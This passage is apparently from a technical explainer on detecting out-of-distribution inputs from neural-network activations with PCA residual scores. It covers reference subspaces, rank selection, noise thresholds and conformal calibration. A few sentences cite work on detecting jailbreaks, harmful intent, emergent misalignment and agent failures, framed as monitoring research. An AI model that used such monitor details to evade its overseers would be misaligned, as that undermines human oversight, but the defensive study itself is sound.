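In practice S has to be estimated, and their second theorem allows for an error of size ε. Suppose that S has rank C and that its smallest non-zero eigenvalue is λ. An input is then certainly OOD if the share of its squared length inside the estimated subspace is less than

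1 − 2ε / (λ − ε).

The theorem uses uncentred features. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.78, so a relative score above 0.22 proves that the input is OOD. Once ε reaches a third of λ, the bound falls to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

The important assumption is that S has rank C, because it rules out familiar variation beyond C dimensions. The worked example violates the corresponding assumption for centred activations because the means span two dimensions but group three varies in a third. A further theorem gives a necessary condition, that familiar inputs span fewer dimensions than all possible inputs do. If familiar activations vary at least slightly in all d directions, as they probably do in most language models, a residual can be unusually large but cannot prove that an input is OOD.

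Seleznova and colleagues tested GradPCA on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each dataset, they used one model pretrained on a larger image dataset and one trained only on that dataset. The table shows GradPCA's average AUROC over several OOD datasets for the two harder cases, alongside that of the strongest competing method for each model.

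| Familiar data | Model | GradPCA | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 0.940 | 0.932 (DICE) |
| CIFAR-100 | not pretrained | 0.860 | 0.886 (GAIA-Z) |
| ImageNet | pretrained | 0.821 | 0.747 (Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet | not pretrained | 0.902 | 0.917 (DICE) |

GradPCA came first on the pretrained models and second on the others. Its main strength is consistency. GAIA-Z, which looks for irregularities in gradients with respect to the input, beat it on one CIFAR-100 model but scored only 0.640 on the other. DICE, which prunes weights before computing the logits, fell to 0.706 on the pretrained ImageNet model. These tests did not include a residual score built from mean activations, so it is hard to say how much of GradPCA's performance comes from using gradients.

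### Averaging over the tokens of a prompt

Some language-model detectors also average within each input, replacing the activations of all the tokens in a prompt with their mean. This can erase the evidence before any comparison with the reference. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy case with two tokens per prompt and two coordinates per token. Each familiar prompt has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD prompt has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The familiar and OOD tokens never overlap, but the mean of every prompt is close to (0, 0), so no score computed from the means can separate the two kinds of prompt.

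Their remedy is attention pooling, a weighted average in which the weights depend on the tokens. For a vector w learned from familiar prompts, a token with activation z gets a weight proportional to exp(β wᵀz), where β controls how uneven the weights are. The detector computes this weighted average for the new prompt and for all the familiar tokens together, and squares the difference between the two along w. It does this for many vectors w and adds the results. When β = 0, all tokens have the same weight, and if there are also as many vectors as coordinates, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance between plain means.

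With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the two tokens of a familiar prompt get weights of 0.98 and 0.02. Their weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96), and its inner product with w is 1.93. The tokens of an OOD prompt get equal weights, so their average is still (0, 0) and its inner product with w is 0. The squared difference from the familiar value of 1.93 is about 3.7 for the OOD prompt and close to 0 for a familiar one.

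A manifold-deviation score can also solve the toy case if it averages residuals instead of activations. The line through (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fits the familiar tokens almost perfectly, while each OOD token lies √2 away from it. Scoring only the last token also avoids averaging activations, but the score then depends on how much of the prompt that one activation reflects.

Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles, with other news sites, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as OOD inputs. With input-token activations, attention pooling reduced the average FPR95 from 27.8% for the best competing method to 4.7%. The largest improvement was on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where FPR95 fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. On English-to-French translation, FPR95 for input tokens fell only from 80.3% to 75.3%, so the method still classified most OOD sentences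 as in-distribution. Averaging over tokens evidently caused much of the error in summarisation but little of it in translation.

### Reference set, groups, layer and weights

At rank K − 1, the reference subspace is the smallest flat space that passes through all the group means. Adding a group to the reference set never shrinks this space, so every activation's absolute score either falls or stays the same. A wider reference set therefore gives fewer false alarms but less sensitivity. If we add a fourth group with mean (1, 1, 5, 0) to the worked example, the means also span the third coordinate. The absolute score of (0, 0, 3, 0) falls from 2 to 0, which fixes the false alarm, but the test input's score also falls, from 1.41 to 1.

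The kinds of input in the reference set probably matter more than the particular examples of each kind. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension around text excerpts in Pythia-6.9B, using five independently drawn reference sets of each size. The excerpts ranked in a similar order each time, which suggests that the particular examples matter little when they are drawn at random from one collection. This evidence is indirect because intrinsic dimension is a different quantity from a residual, and it doesn't show what happens when a whole topic is missing.

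Regrouping the same inputs also changes the score. If we merge groups one and two of the worked example, their common mean is (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0), and the reference shrinks to a line through this point and (0, 0, 1, 0). The residual of group one's old mean, (3, 0, 1, 0), rises from zero to 2.12. Finer groups generally move variance from within groups to between them, but the shift can be small. In Pythia-6.9B, Abrahao found that ten categories captured 6.4% of the variance and grouping by all 559 tokens captured 11.5%. Smaller groups also have noisier means because each mean averages fewer inputs.

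*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) found that image classifiers trained with coarse labels detected OOD inputs less well than those trained with fine labels. This is similar evidence, but in that study the labels changed the network itself as well as the reference.

The best layer can depend on the data as well as the model. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of vision model and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice, but that the best combinations of layers varied with the familiar dataset. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that some earlier layers beat the final output, and that the type of shift determined which ones. Both papers used scores based on a classifier's confidence or energy, so their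 rankings of layers may not carry over to residuals.

For language models, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) shows how much the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones can depend on the layer. The choice of layer hardly mattered in three model families, but in Qwen2.5, projection-based scores had an AUROC below 0.80 at every layer from 2 to 20 and 0.975 at layer 22 of the instruction-tuned version. Testing only a middle layer of Qwen2.5 would have made the method look mediocre.

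Labelled OOD examples make it easy to pick the best layer, but they are often unavailable, and a layer that suits one kind of OOD input may not suit another. Meza De la Jara and colleagues select layers without OOD examples, by choosing the combination whose scores for familiar inputs are most concentrated in a histogram. With ImageNet as the familiar data, this cut one CLIP model's average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, although FPR95 rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one of the four OOD datasets.

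A reference is also specific to one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes the activations of familiar inputs, so μ and U have to be fitted again even if the reference set stays the same, and the new fit may work less well. Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without class labels, on single-domain datasets. The effective rank of its activations fell during fine-tuning, while the OOD detection error rate tended to rise.

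The group structure also changes during pretraining. Abrahao found that in the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to 5–7% by mid-training, and partly recovered in four of six models. Scores from two checkpoints of the same model are therefore not directly comparable.

### Two checks on a reference

One check is to leave out each familiar group in turn, fit μ and U again on the other K − 1 groups, and compare the scores of the omitted group's members with those of held-out members of the remaining groups. This is useful because at rank K − 1 every group mean has a residual of zero by construction, so the original fit cannot show how the score treats a group left out of the fit. In the worked example, leaving out group one raises the relative score of its mean from 0 to 0.8.

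An AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the score will miss unfamiliar inputs that are about as different from the reference set as the omitted group is. A high AUROC is good for detection, but it also means that the score will raise false alarms on any familiar group missing from the reference set.

Yang, Kar and colleagues ran a similar test by training classifiers on about two-thirds of the classes in each dataset and treating the rest as OOD. ViM's average AUROC was 0.91 against images from other domains but only 0.74 against the withheld classes. The gap was even wider for a Mahalanobis detector using the original DINOv2, which looked almost perfect against images from other domains (0.996) but scored only 0.62 against the withheld classes.

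The other check is to split the reference set into two random halves, keeping every group in both, and fit a subspace to each. Principal angles measure how far apart the two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to r angles. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) explains, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂, where the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. If all the cosines are close to 1, the subspaces nearly coincide, even if PCA found different individual directions within them.

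Papers summarise the angles differently. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) reports only the cosine of the smallest angle, which is too lenient for this purpose. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have cosines of 1 and 0, so they would get a perfect score of 1. *Arithmetic in the Wild* averages all the cosines, which gives 0.5 for the same planes, and compares the result with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) refits the subspace on bootstrap samples (random draws from the data with replacement), measures stability as 1 minus the average sine of the angles, and excludes layers where stability is low.

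In high dimensions, chance agreement is small. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is 10/4,096, or about 0.002. This baseline is therefore easy to beat, and a usable reference should have even its smallest cosine fairly close to 1.

A stable subspace can still be a bad reference, because both halves leave out the same things. In the worked example, two large random halves would give nearly the same plane, and (0, 0, 3, 0) would score high against either one.

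## How many dimensions should the reference subspace have?

The rank r sets how much familiar variation the reference subspace contains. If r is too low, the residual includes real differences among familiar inputs, and those inputs get high scores. If r is too high, the subspace also includes noise and, eventually, the directions in which OOD inputs differ from familiar ones.

The worked example shows both errors. The first of its two directions accounts for 9 of the 12 units of squared length, or 75% of the variance between the group means. The centred test input (1, 1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to this direction, so at rank 1 the whole vector is residual and its relative score rises to 1, from 0.5 at rank 2. But the mean of group three is also perpendicular to this direction, so it also gets a relative score of 1. The table also includes (0, 0, 3, 0), the member of group three from the previous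 section. Ranks 3 and 4 add the third and fourth coordinate axes, which lie outside the span of the group means.

| Rank | Test input (2, 2, 2, 1) | Mean of group three | Familiar input (0, 0, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only rank 3 gives the test input a higher score than both familiar activations. Adding a direction never increases any score, so a good rank is one at which familiar scores have dropped a lot and OOD scores have not. Which ranks meet this criterion depends on where the OOD inputs lie, and we can't learn that from the reference set. Most selection rules therefore use other information, usually the singular values.

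### A fixed share of the variance

The simplest rule keeps the smallest r for which

σ₁² + … + σ_r² ≥ τ (σ₁² + … + σ_m²),

where σ₁ to σ_m are all the singular values in decreasing order and τ is usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. In the worked example, all three values of τ give rank 2. The rule assumes that familiar structure is strong and noise is weak, so that cutting off the weakest directions removes mostly noise.

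The choice of τ is largely a convention. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) followed an earlier method for comparing layers and used 99% to study how image models respond to rotations and shifts. Its results showed the same pattern for values from 95% to 99.5%, but the paper measured similarity between representations rather than detecting OOD inputs.

For detection, the best evidence comes from factory inspection. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) looks for defects such as scratches in photographs of manufactured goods. It cuts each photograph into small patches, computes an activation for each patch with DINOv2, and runs PCA on the activations from as few as one defect-free photograph and 30 rotated copies of it. A patch's score is its squared residual, and a photograph's score is the average over its highest-scoring 1% of patches. The table shows the AUROC on two collections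 of photographs, with the subspace fitted to one defect-free photograph per product.

| Share of variance kept | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.980 | 0.922 |
| 97% | 0.981 | 0.924 |
| 99% | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| 100% | 0.456 | 0.353 |

The choice between 95% and 99% hardly matters here. At 100%, the subspace fills the whole space and the residual should be zero, so the scores are presumably just rounding error, which would explain why they are useless. Rounding error may well differ between normal and defective patches, and this could push the AUROC below 0.5. The test includes no values between 99% and 100%, a range that can cover most of the dimensions, so it doesn't show where detection starts to fail.

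Group means raise a further problem, because τ is then a share of the variance between the means, which may be a small part of the variation among familiar inputs. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to a large set of such means. They had three chat models play 275 characters, such as an editor or a jester, and answer 240 questions under five instructions per character. Another model judged how fully each response adopted the role. For each character, they averaged middle-layer activations over the response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 means per model.

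Explaining 70% of the variance between these means took 4 dimensions in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The same τ thus gives ranks that differ almost fivefold across models for much the same list of characters. All three ranks are far below the K − 1 limit of hundreds of dimensions.

Lu and colleagues then found that the persona components explain only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses. A detector built on these components would therefore count about two-thirds or more of the variance in ordinary chat as deviation, even with a τ that looks generous.

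### The participation ratio

The participation ratio estimates the number of dimensions without a threshold:

r_eff = (σ₁² + … + σ_m²)² / (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_m⁴).

If all m singular values are equal, the ratio is m. It falls towards 1 as one singular value grows relative to the others. In the worked example, it is 12² / (9² + 3²) = 144/90, or 1.6, which rounds to 2. Some papers call this ratio the effective rank, but others use that name for different formulas.

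The participation ratio can be far lower than the number of directions in which activations vary. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained small networks with 512-dimensional activations to recognise ten handwritten digits. Before neural collapse, three networks had between 105 and 138 singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest, but their participation ratios were only 7 to 8, close to K − 1 = 9. By the time the classes had collapsed, the number of singular values above that threshold had dropped to between 45 and 50, while the participation ratio had barely changed. Most of the weak directions evidently held very little variance.

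The participation ratio tends to set r too low when one direction is much stronger than the rest. If the squared singular values are 100 and ten 1s, the ratio is 1.2, and rounding it to r = 1 would discard all ten weaker directions whether or not they reflect real structure. The ratio measures how concentrated the variance is, and there is no particular reason that number should also be the best choice of r.

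### ViM's fixed sizes

Wang and colleagues set the rank of ViM from the number of activation coordinates rather than from the singular values. They keep 1,000 dimensions if activations have more than 1,500 coordinates and 512 otherwise. For models with fewer coordinates than classes, they also suggest a rank between one-third and two-thirds of the number of coordinates. On two image classifiers, performance changed little over a wide range of ranks. Some of this stability may come from the logits in the ViM score, which do not depend on the rank.

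*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) attributes different cut-offs to the ViM paper: 1,000 dimensions for models with at least 2,048 coordinates, 512 for models with 768 to 2,047, and half the coordinates for smaller models. The rule for smaller models is a useful addition, because 512 dimensions would leave no residual in a model with 384 coordinates. For the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1,536 coordinates, the original rule gives 1,000 dimensions but the later version gives 512.

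These sizes come from image classifiers with about a thousand classes and a subspace fitted to individual activations. They do not carry over to group means, since twelve groups give at most eleven dimensions. Even for individual activations, if a language model has 4,096 coordinates, the fixed size of 1,000 is below the suggested minimum of one-third (1,365).

### How large a singular value can noise produce?

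Group means contain sampling error, so they differ even when the groups do not. Suppose that activations have d = 4,096 coordinates and that the reference set has K = 12 groups of 100 inputs each. Within each group, activations vary independently in every direction with a variance of 1. Averaging 100 of them leaves an error with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate of the mean. From these errors alone, the matrix of means has singular values up to about

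(√4096 + √12) / √100 = (64 + 3.5) / 10 ≈ 6.7.

Most of this comes from the number of coordinates. A small error of 0.1 in each of 4,096 coordinates produces an error vector of length 6.4. The groups would need 10,000 inputs each to lower the limit to 0.67.

If all twelve groups have the same true mean, centring leaves eleven non-zero singular values, all between about 6.1 and 6.7. Each direction then holds roughly 9% of the variance between the means. A 90% rule would keep ten of these meaningless directions, and a 95% or 99% rule would keep all eleven. The participation ratio would also be about 11. Both methods measure only how the variance is distributed across directions, not whether it is large enough to reflect real differences between the groups.

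Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, write the 6.7 cut-off as (1 + √β)√d s, where β = K/d and s is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry, here 0.1. They call this limit the bulk edge because the singular values of noise form a bulk that ends there. They note that the "elbow" people look for in a plot of singular values also lies at this edge.

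However, a direction just above the edge is a poor estimate of the true one, and keeping it can add more error than it removes. Gavish and Donoho derive the cut-off that minimises the mean squared error when reconstructing the noiseless matrix. It is λ√d s, with

λ = √( 2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)) ).

For a square matrix, λ is 4/√3, or about 2.309. In one of their examples, a 100 × 100 matrix has true singular values of 1.7 and 2.5, and the bulk edge is at 2. Adding noise moves the two values to about 2.29 and 2.90. Both are above the edge, but only the second is above 2.309. For the twelve group means, λ is 1.42 and the cut-off is 1.42 × 6.4, or about 9.1.

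When s is unknown, they multiply the median singular value by a constant that depends on β. This works if most singular values are noise. With only twelve groups, real differences between the groups can easily account for half of the singular values, which makes the median too high. Estimating s from the variance within the groups is safer, and is possible if the individual activations were stored.

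The corresponding result for PCA on individual activations is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For n activations of pure noise with variance σ² in every direction, PCA should ideally find a variance of σ² everywhere. Instead, the non-zero variances it finds spread out between

σ²(1 − √γ)² and σ²(1 + √γ)², where γ = d/n.

With the same 1,200 inputs and σ² = 1, γ is 3.4 and the upper limit is 8.1, so the strongest direction appears to have about eight times its true variance. With 40,960 inputs, the limit drops to 1.7.

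*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) applies this law to the activations of language models, both to detect unreliable output and to compress the models. It also notes that PCA can distinguish a real direction from noise only if the direction's true variance exceeds σ²(1 + √γ). Otherwise, the variance PCA finds falls within the range that noise produces. In the example, this threshold is 2.8 times the noise variance with 1,200 inputs and 1.3 times with 40,960. A rank cut-off at the noise limit will therefore miss real but weak directions when the reference set is small.

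### Unequal noise

All these formulas assume that noise is equally strong in every direction. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the formulas can give too many or too few dimensions. Ettori concedes that real networks rarely behave like pure noise and treats the law as a reference point.

If the total within-group variance of the twelve groups is still 4,096 but half of it lies in a single direction, the sampling error of the means is much larger in that direction. Noise alone then produces one singular value of about 16 and ten between roughly 4.3 and 4.8. A cut-off at 6.7 would accept the value near 16 as a real difference between groups, and could also reject real differences with singular values between 4.8 and 6.7.

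Accepting the noise direction may improve a manifold-deviation score, though it is a mistake if the aim is to learn how the groups differ. Noise in the group means is familiar variation that averaging failed to remove, so the noise direction lies close to the one in which familiar inputs vary most within their groups. Including it would cut the expected squared residual of a familiar input by nearly half. When noise is equal in all directions, an extra direction has little effect, since it removes only about 1 of the 4,096 units of squared residual from a familiar input. The random-matrix cut-offs are therefore best read as showing how many group differences the data support. They don't establish that a higher rank would detect OOD inputs less well.

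### Comparison with shuffled data

Parallel analysis replaces the noise formula with noise made from the data. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) describes the usual version, which starts from a centred matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate.

1. Compute the singular values of the matrix.
2. Shuffle the entries within each column separately and compute the singular values again. Repeat this, 19 times by default.
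3. Keep the first direction if its singular value exceeds the first singular value of every shuffled matrix.
4. Compare the second singular value with the second ones from the shuffled matrices, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

Shuffling leaves the variance of each coordinate unchanged but breaks the correlations between coordinates. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains that this preserves noise while destroying low-rank structure, and proves that in certain models the method finds the large components but misses smaller ones. If the data are pure noise, the first direction still has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, because each of the twenty matrices (the original and its 19 shuffled copies) is equally likely to have the largest value.

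One very strong direction can hide weaker ones, which Dobriban calls shadowing. Shuffling preserves the variance that the strong direction adds to many coordinates, so the shuffled matrices contain too much noise. To counter this, Dobriban and Owen subtract each accepted direction before recomputing the noise level for the next. They also calculate the noise edge from each coordinate's variance instead of shuffling, which is faster and gives the same answer every time. On a set of human genetic data, they judged that both versions and ordinary parallel analysis kept too many directions, and preferred a variant with a stricter cut-off.

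The method allows each coordinate to have its own noise level but assumes that noise is uncorrelated across coordinates. This assumption is harmless or even helpful for individual activations, because the subspace should capture correlated within-group variation. It is a flaw when the method is applied to group means, because the method then treats correlated sampling error as structure.

Column shuffling also has little power when there are few means. In the worked example, the three centred means have first coordinates 2, −1, −1 and second coordinates −1, 2, −1. The largest squared singular value is either 9 or 12 after any shuffle. The observed value is 9, which never exceeds a shuffled value, so parallel analysis would keep no directions.

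Shuffling the group labels makes more sense. This means subtracting each group's mean from its activations, randomly assigning the residuals to K groups of the original sizes, and computing the singular values of the new group means. Repeating this shows how large the singular values can get from sampling error alone. Each residual vector stays intact, so the shuffle preserves all correlations and unequal variances. The resulting limit is close to 6.7 when the noise is equal in all directions and around 16 when half the variance is in one direction, so there is no need to choose a formula in advance. However, the procedure still only tests whether the groups differ.

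### Tuning on OOD examples

If some OOD examples are available, one can try many ranks and keep the one with the highest AUROC. This is the only rule that optimises detection directly, and Wang and colleagues recommend it where an application permits. However, the chosen rank is then tuned to the kinds of OOD input in those examples.

In the worked example, tuning the rank on the OOD input (2, 2, 2, 1) would select rank 3, where that input scores 0.25 and both familiar activations score 0. A different OOD input, (1, 1, 6, 0), differs from the centre only in the third coordinate, which the rank-3 subspace contains, so it scores 0 and the detector misses it. At rank 2 its relative score would have been 1, higher than the 0.67 of (0, 0, 3, 0). The best rank therefore depends on the OOD input, and these two inputs need different ranks.

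Wang and colleagues report a similar conflict for α, the constant that weights the residual in ViM. They say it is easy to tune α for some OOD datasets but hard to improve results on all of them at once. They also warn against tuning any setting on the in-distribution images later used to compute AUROC and FPR95, because the results will overstate the detector's performance.

Some of the tuning examples may not be OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use as OOD data for ImageNet. Of the images they could classify, 59.5% in Places and 25.6% in Textures showed an object from an ImageNet class. Tuning on such data favors ranks that give high scores to familiar objects.

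### Why the rank needs held-out inputs

The residuals of the fitting data are too small to use for choosing the rank, because PCA minimises them and so fits the noise in the reference set along with the structure. In the Marchenko–Pastur example with 1,200 inputs, the first direction reduces the squared residual by an average of 8.1 units for fitting activations but only 1 unit for new ones.

The gap becomes extreme at high ranks. Any 1,200 points lie in a flat space of 1,199 dimensions, so at rank 1,199 every fitting activation has a residual of zero. A new activation from the same population still has 4,096 − 1,199 = 2,897 directions outside the subspace, and its expected residual is about 54. Every new familiar input would therefore look unusual compared with the fitting data. Truong and Phan, whose activations had 512 coordinates, treated reference sets of 100 and 500 inputs as stress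 tests for a similar reason and based their main results on sets of 1,000 or more.

Group means have zero residuals at rank K − 1, which hides the problem in the same way. In the twelve-group example, the mean of 100 fresh inputs from one group would lie about 7 to 9 units from the subspace.

Held-out familiar inputs remove this bias, provided they are truly separate. Rotated copies of one photograph, or paraphrases of one prompt, have to stay together on one side of the split. But picking the rank with the smallest held-out residual doesn't work, because an extra direction never makes any residual longer and the highest rank always wins. What matters is how much each direction helps. A direction chosen at random from those outside the subspace would reduce the average squared residual by

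(average held-out squared residual) / (d − r).

If the next PCA direction does no better than this baseline on held-out inputs, it has probably captured only noise, and there is little reason to add more dimensions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so PCA may beat the baseline for hundreds of dimensions. The test therefore gives more an upper limit on the rank than a best value.

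One can choose a rank below that limit without OOD data by repeating the leave-one-group-out check from the previous section at several ranks. If the AUROC for the omitted groups is nearly flat over a wide range, as it was for defects in Lendering and colleagues' test, any rank in that range will do. If it has a sharp peak, the choice depends heavily on which groups were in the reference set. The inputs used to choose the rank also influence the scores, so setting the alarm threshold requires a separate set of familiar inputs.

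## How large must a deviation be to count as unusual?

A relative score of 0.995 means that 99.5% of the activation's squared length (measured from the centre) lies outside the reference subspace. This is not necessarily extreme, because if activations have 4,096 coordinates and the subspace has rank 20, a vector pointing in a random direction gets this score on average.

### What chance alone gives

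If a vector of length 1 has a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, an r-dimensional reference subspace contains r/d of its squared length on average. To see why, suppose the first r coordinate axes span the subspace. The d squared coordinates sum to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages 1/d and the first r together average r/d. With d = 4,096 and r = 20, the subspace contains 0.49% of the squared length on average, and the remaining 99.51% is residual.

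Individual random vectors stay close to this average. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025) proves in an appendix that the share inside the subspace follows a Beta distribution with parameters r/2 and (d − r)/2. In the example, the share's standard deviation is 0.15 percentage points, so about 95% of random vectors have a relative score between 0.992 and 0.998. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) proves that the same distribution holds for a fixed vector and a randomly drawn subspace.

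A score of 0.995 is not, by itself, evidence that the model processes an input with a separate mechanism. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) makes the same point about low overlap with a subspace of task directions.

An input is unusual if its score is high compared with the scores of held-out familiar inputs. Chance is the wrong baseline because real activations do not point in random directions. Suppose that familiar inputs score between 0.60 and 0.70 and a new input scores 0.85. The new input is unusual because it scores higher than any familiar input, even though its score is far below the chance value of 0.995. A score of 0.99 would be unremarkable if familiar inputs also scored that high.

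### Random subspaces and claims about geometry

Random subspaces are useful for testing other claims, such as that two concepts occupy separate parts of activation space. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, drew 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same ranks as the fitted ones and took the fifth percentile of their smallest principal angles. It also required a margin of 10° so that pairs only slightly closer than chance would not count as overlapping.

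An overlap can be far above chance without being specific to the property being studied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compared rank-4 subspaces for a model's persona, fitted separately in domains such as medicine and code. Their average overlap was 0.513 (1 would mean identical subspaces), about 657 times the chance value of 4/5,120. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more (0.801), and those for topic overlapped less (0.455). The comparison with chance shows that persona subspaces share structure across domains, but not that this is specific to personas.

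A stricter baseline can remove most of an apparent effect. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between six-dimensional subspaces from different model families. Shuffling the words gave an overlap of only 0.025, but a stricter baseline, which kept the length of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction, gave 0.636. Most of the overlap evidently came from which words move far, leaving only about 0.06 for the directions in which they move.

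### A quantile of familiar scores

The simplest detection threshold is a quantile of the scores of familiar inputs that were not used for the fit or to choose the rank. To flag about 1% of familiar inputs, one can score 1,000 of these held-out inputs and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. This works for both absolute and relative scores and requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

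Many papers report results at the 95th percentile. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines the threshold for FPR95 this way. This threshold is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a deployed detector that used it would flag one in twenty ordinary inputs.

The rate of false alarms also depends on which inputs are in the held-out sample. If those inputs are drawn independently, a threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores has a true false-alarm rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. The detection rate can vary far more. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reran a jailbreak detector on a Mistral model with different random draws. The overall AUROC changed relatively little, but the detection rate for one family of attacks ranged from 0 to 100%. Redrawing only the reference examples, with the test prompts fixed, gave the same range.

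### The classical limit for PCA residuals

Engineers who monitor factories have used PCA residuals for decades. They call the squared absolute score ‖e‖² the Q statistic, and *Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes it as the usual default when only normal data are available. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, proposed a limit for Q that depends only on variances. Let λ_j be the variance of familiar activations along the j-th principal direction, and sum its powers over the directions left out of the subspace:

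θ₁ = Σ λ_j, θ₂ = Σ λ_j², θ₃ = Σ λ_j³, each over j > r.

With h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃ / (3θ₂²), the limit that a familiar input should exceed with probability α is, as *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) writes it out,

Q_α = θ₁ [ 1 − θ₂h₀(1 − h₀)/θ₁² + z_α √(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ ]^(1/h₀).

Here z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 2.33 for α = 1%. The average of Q is θ₁. Q has a skewed distribution, but Q raised to the power h₀ is roughly normal, so the formula can use z_α.

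For example, suppose that d = 4,096, r = 20 and the variance is 1 in each of the 4,076 directions outside the subspace. All three sums are then 4,076 and h₀ is 1/3. The 1% limit is 4,289, only 5% above the average. With so many directions, random fluctuations largely cancel out, so the squared residuals of familiar inputs should hardly vary.

If the reference is built from group means, the variances have to be calculated from the residuals of individual familiar activations. At rank K − 1, calculating them from the singular values of the means would give a limit of zero.

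The formula assumes that familiar activations follow a multivariate normal distribution, and in high dimensions even a mild violation can make the limit very inaccurate. In the example, suppose half of the familiar inputs have a variance of 0.9 in every outside direction and the other half have 1.1. The average variance is still 1, so the limit is still 4,289. But squared residuals in the second half now average about 4,484, and about 97% of them exceed the limit. The detector would flag about 49% of familiar inputs instead of 1%. Variance seems quite likely to differ this much between, say, short and long prompts.

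Jackson and Mudholkar also treat the covariance matrix as known, which is reasonable for a machine with a long record of normal operation but less so for a few thousand activations with 4,096 coordinates. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) recommends an alternative limit due to Box, which approximates Q by a scaled chi-squared variable but relies on the same assumption of normality. Both limits are useful mainly because they can set a very low false-alarm rate, such as 1 in 100,000, without 100,000 held-out inputs, but such rates depend on the far tail of the distribution, where the normal assumption is hardest to trust.

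### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns a score into a statement about rank. Given n calibration scores from held-out familiar inputs, the p-value of a new input is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new input's score, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new input scores higher than all of them.

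A familiar input gets a p-value of α or less with probability at most α, provided that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, which gives the bound. The guarantee doesn't require activations to be normally distributed or the subspace to fit them well.

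With 1,000 calibration scores, flagging every input with p ≤ 0.01 is the same as setting the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The conformal argument proves that, for any sample size, this rule keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1% on average over calibration sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that the guarantee holds only on average. A team has only one calibration set, and if its highest scores happen to be unusually low, the false-alarm rate stays too high for as long as the team uses it. The paper therefore constructs larger p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

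Exchangeability fails if the team used the calibration inputs to help choose the rank, or if users have moved on to new topics since the team collected those inputs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested an internal anomaly score for language-model agents. An outdated set of trusted runs lowered the score's AUROC, and recalibrating on new trusted runs restored it.

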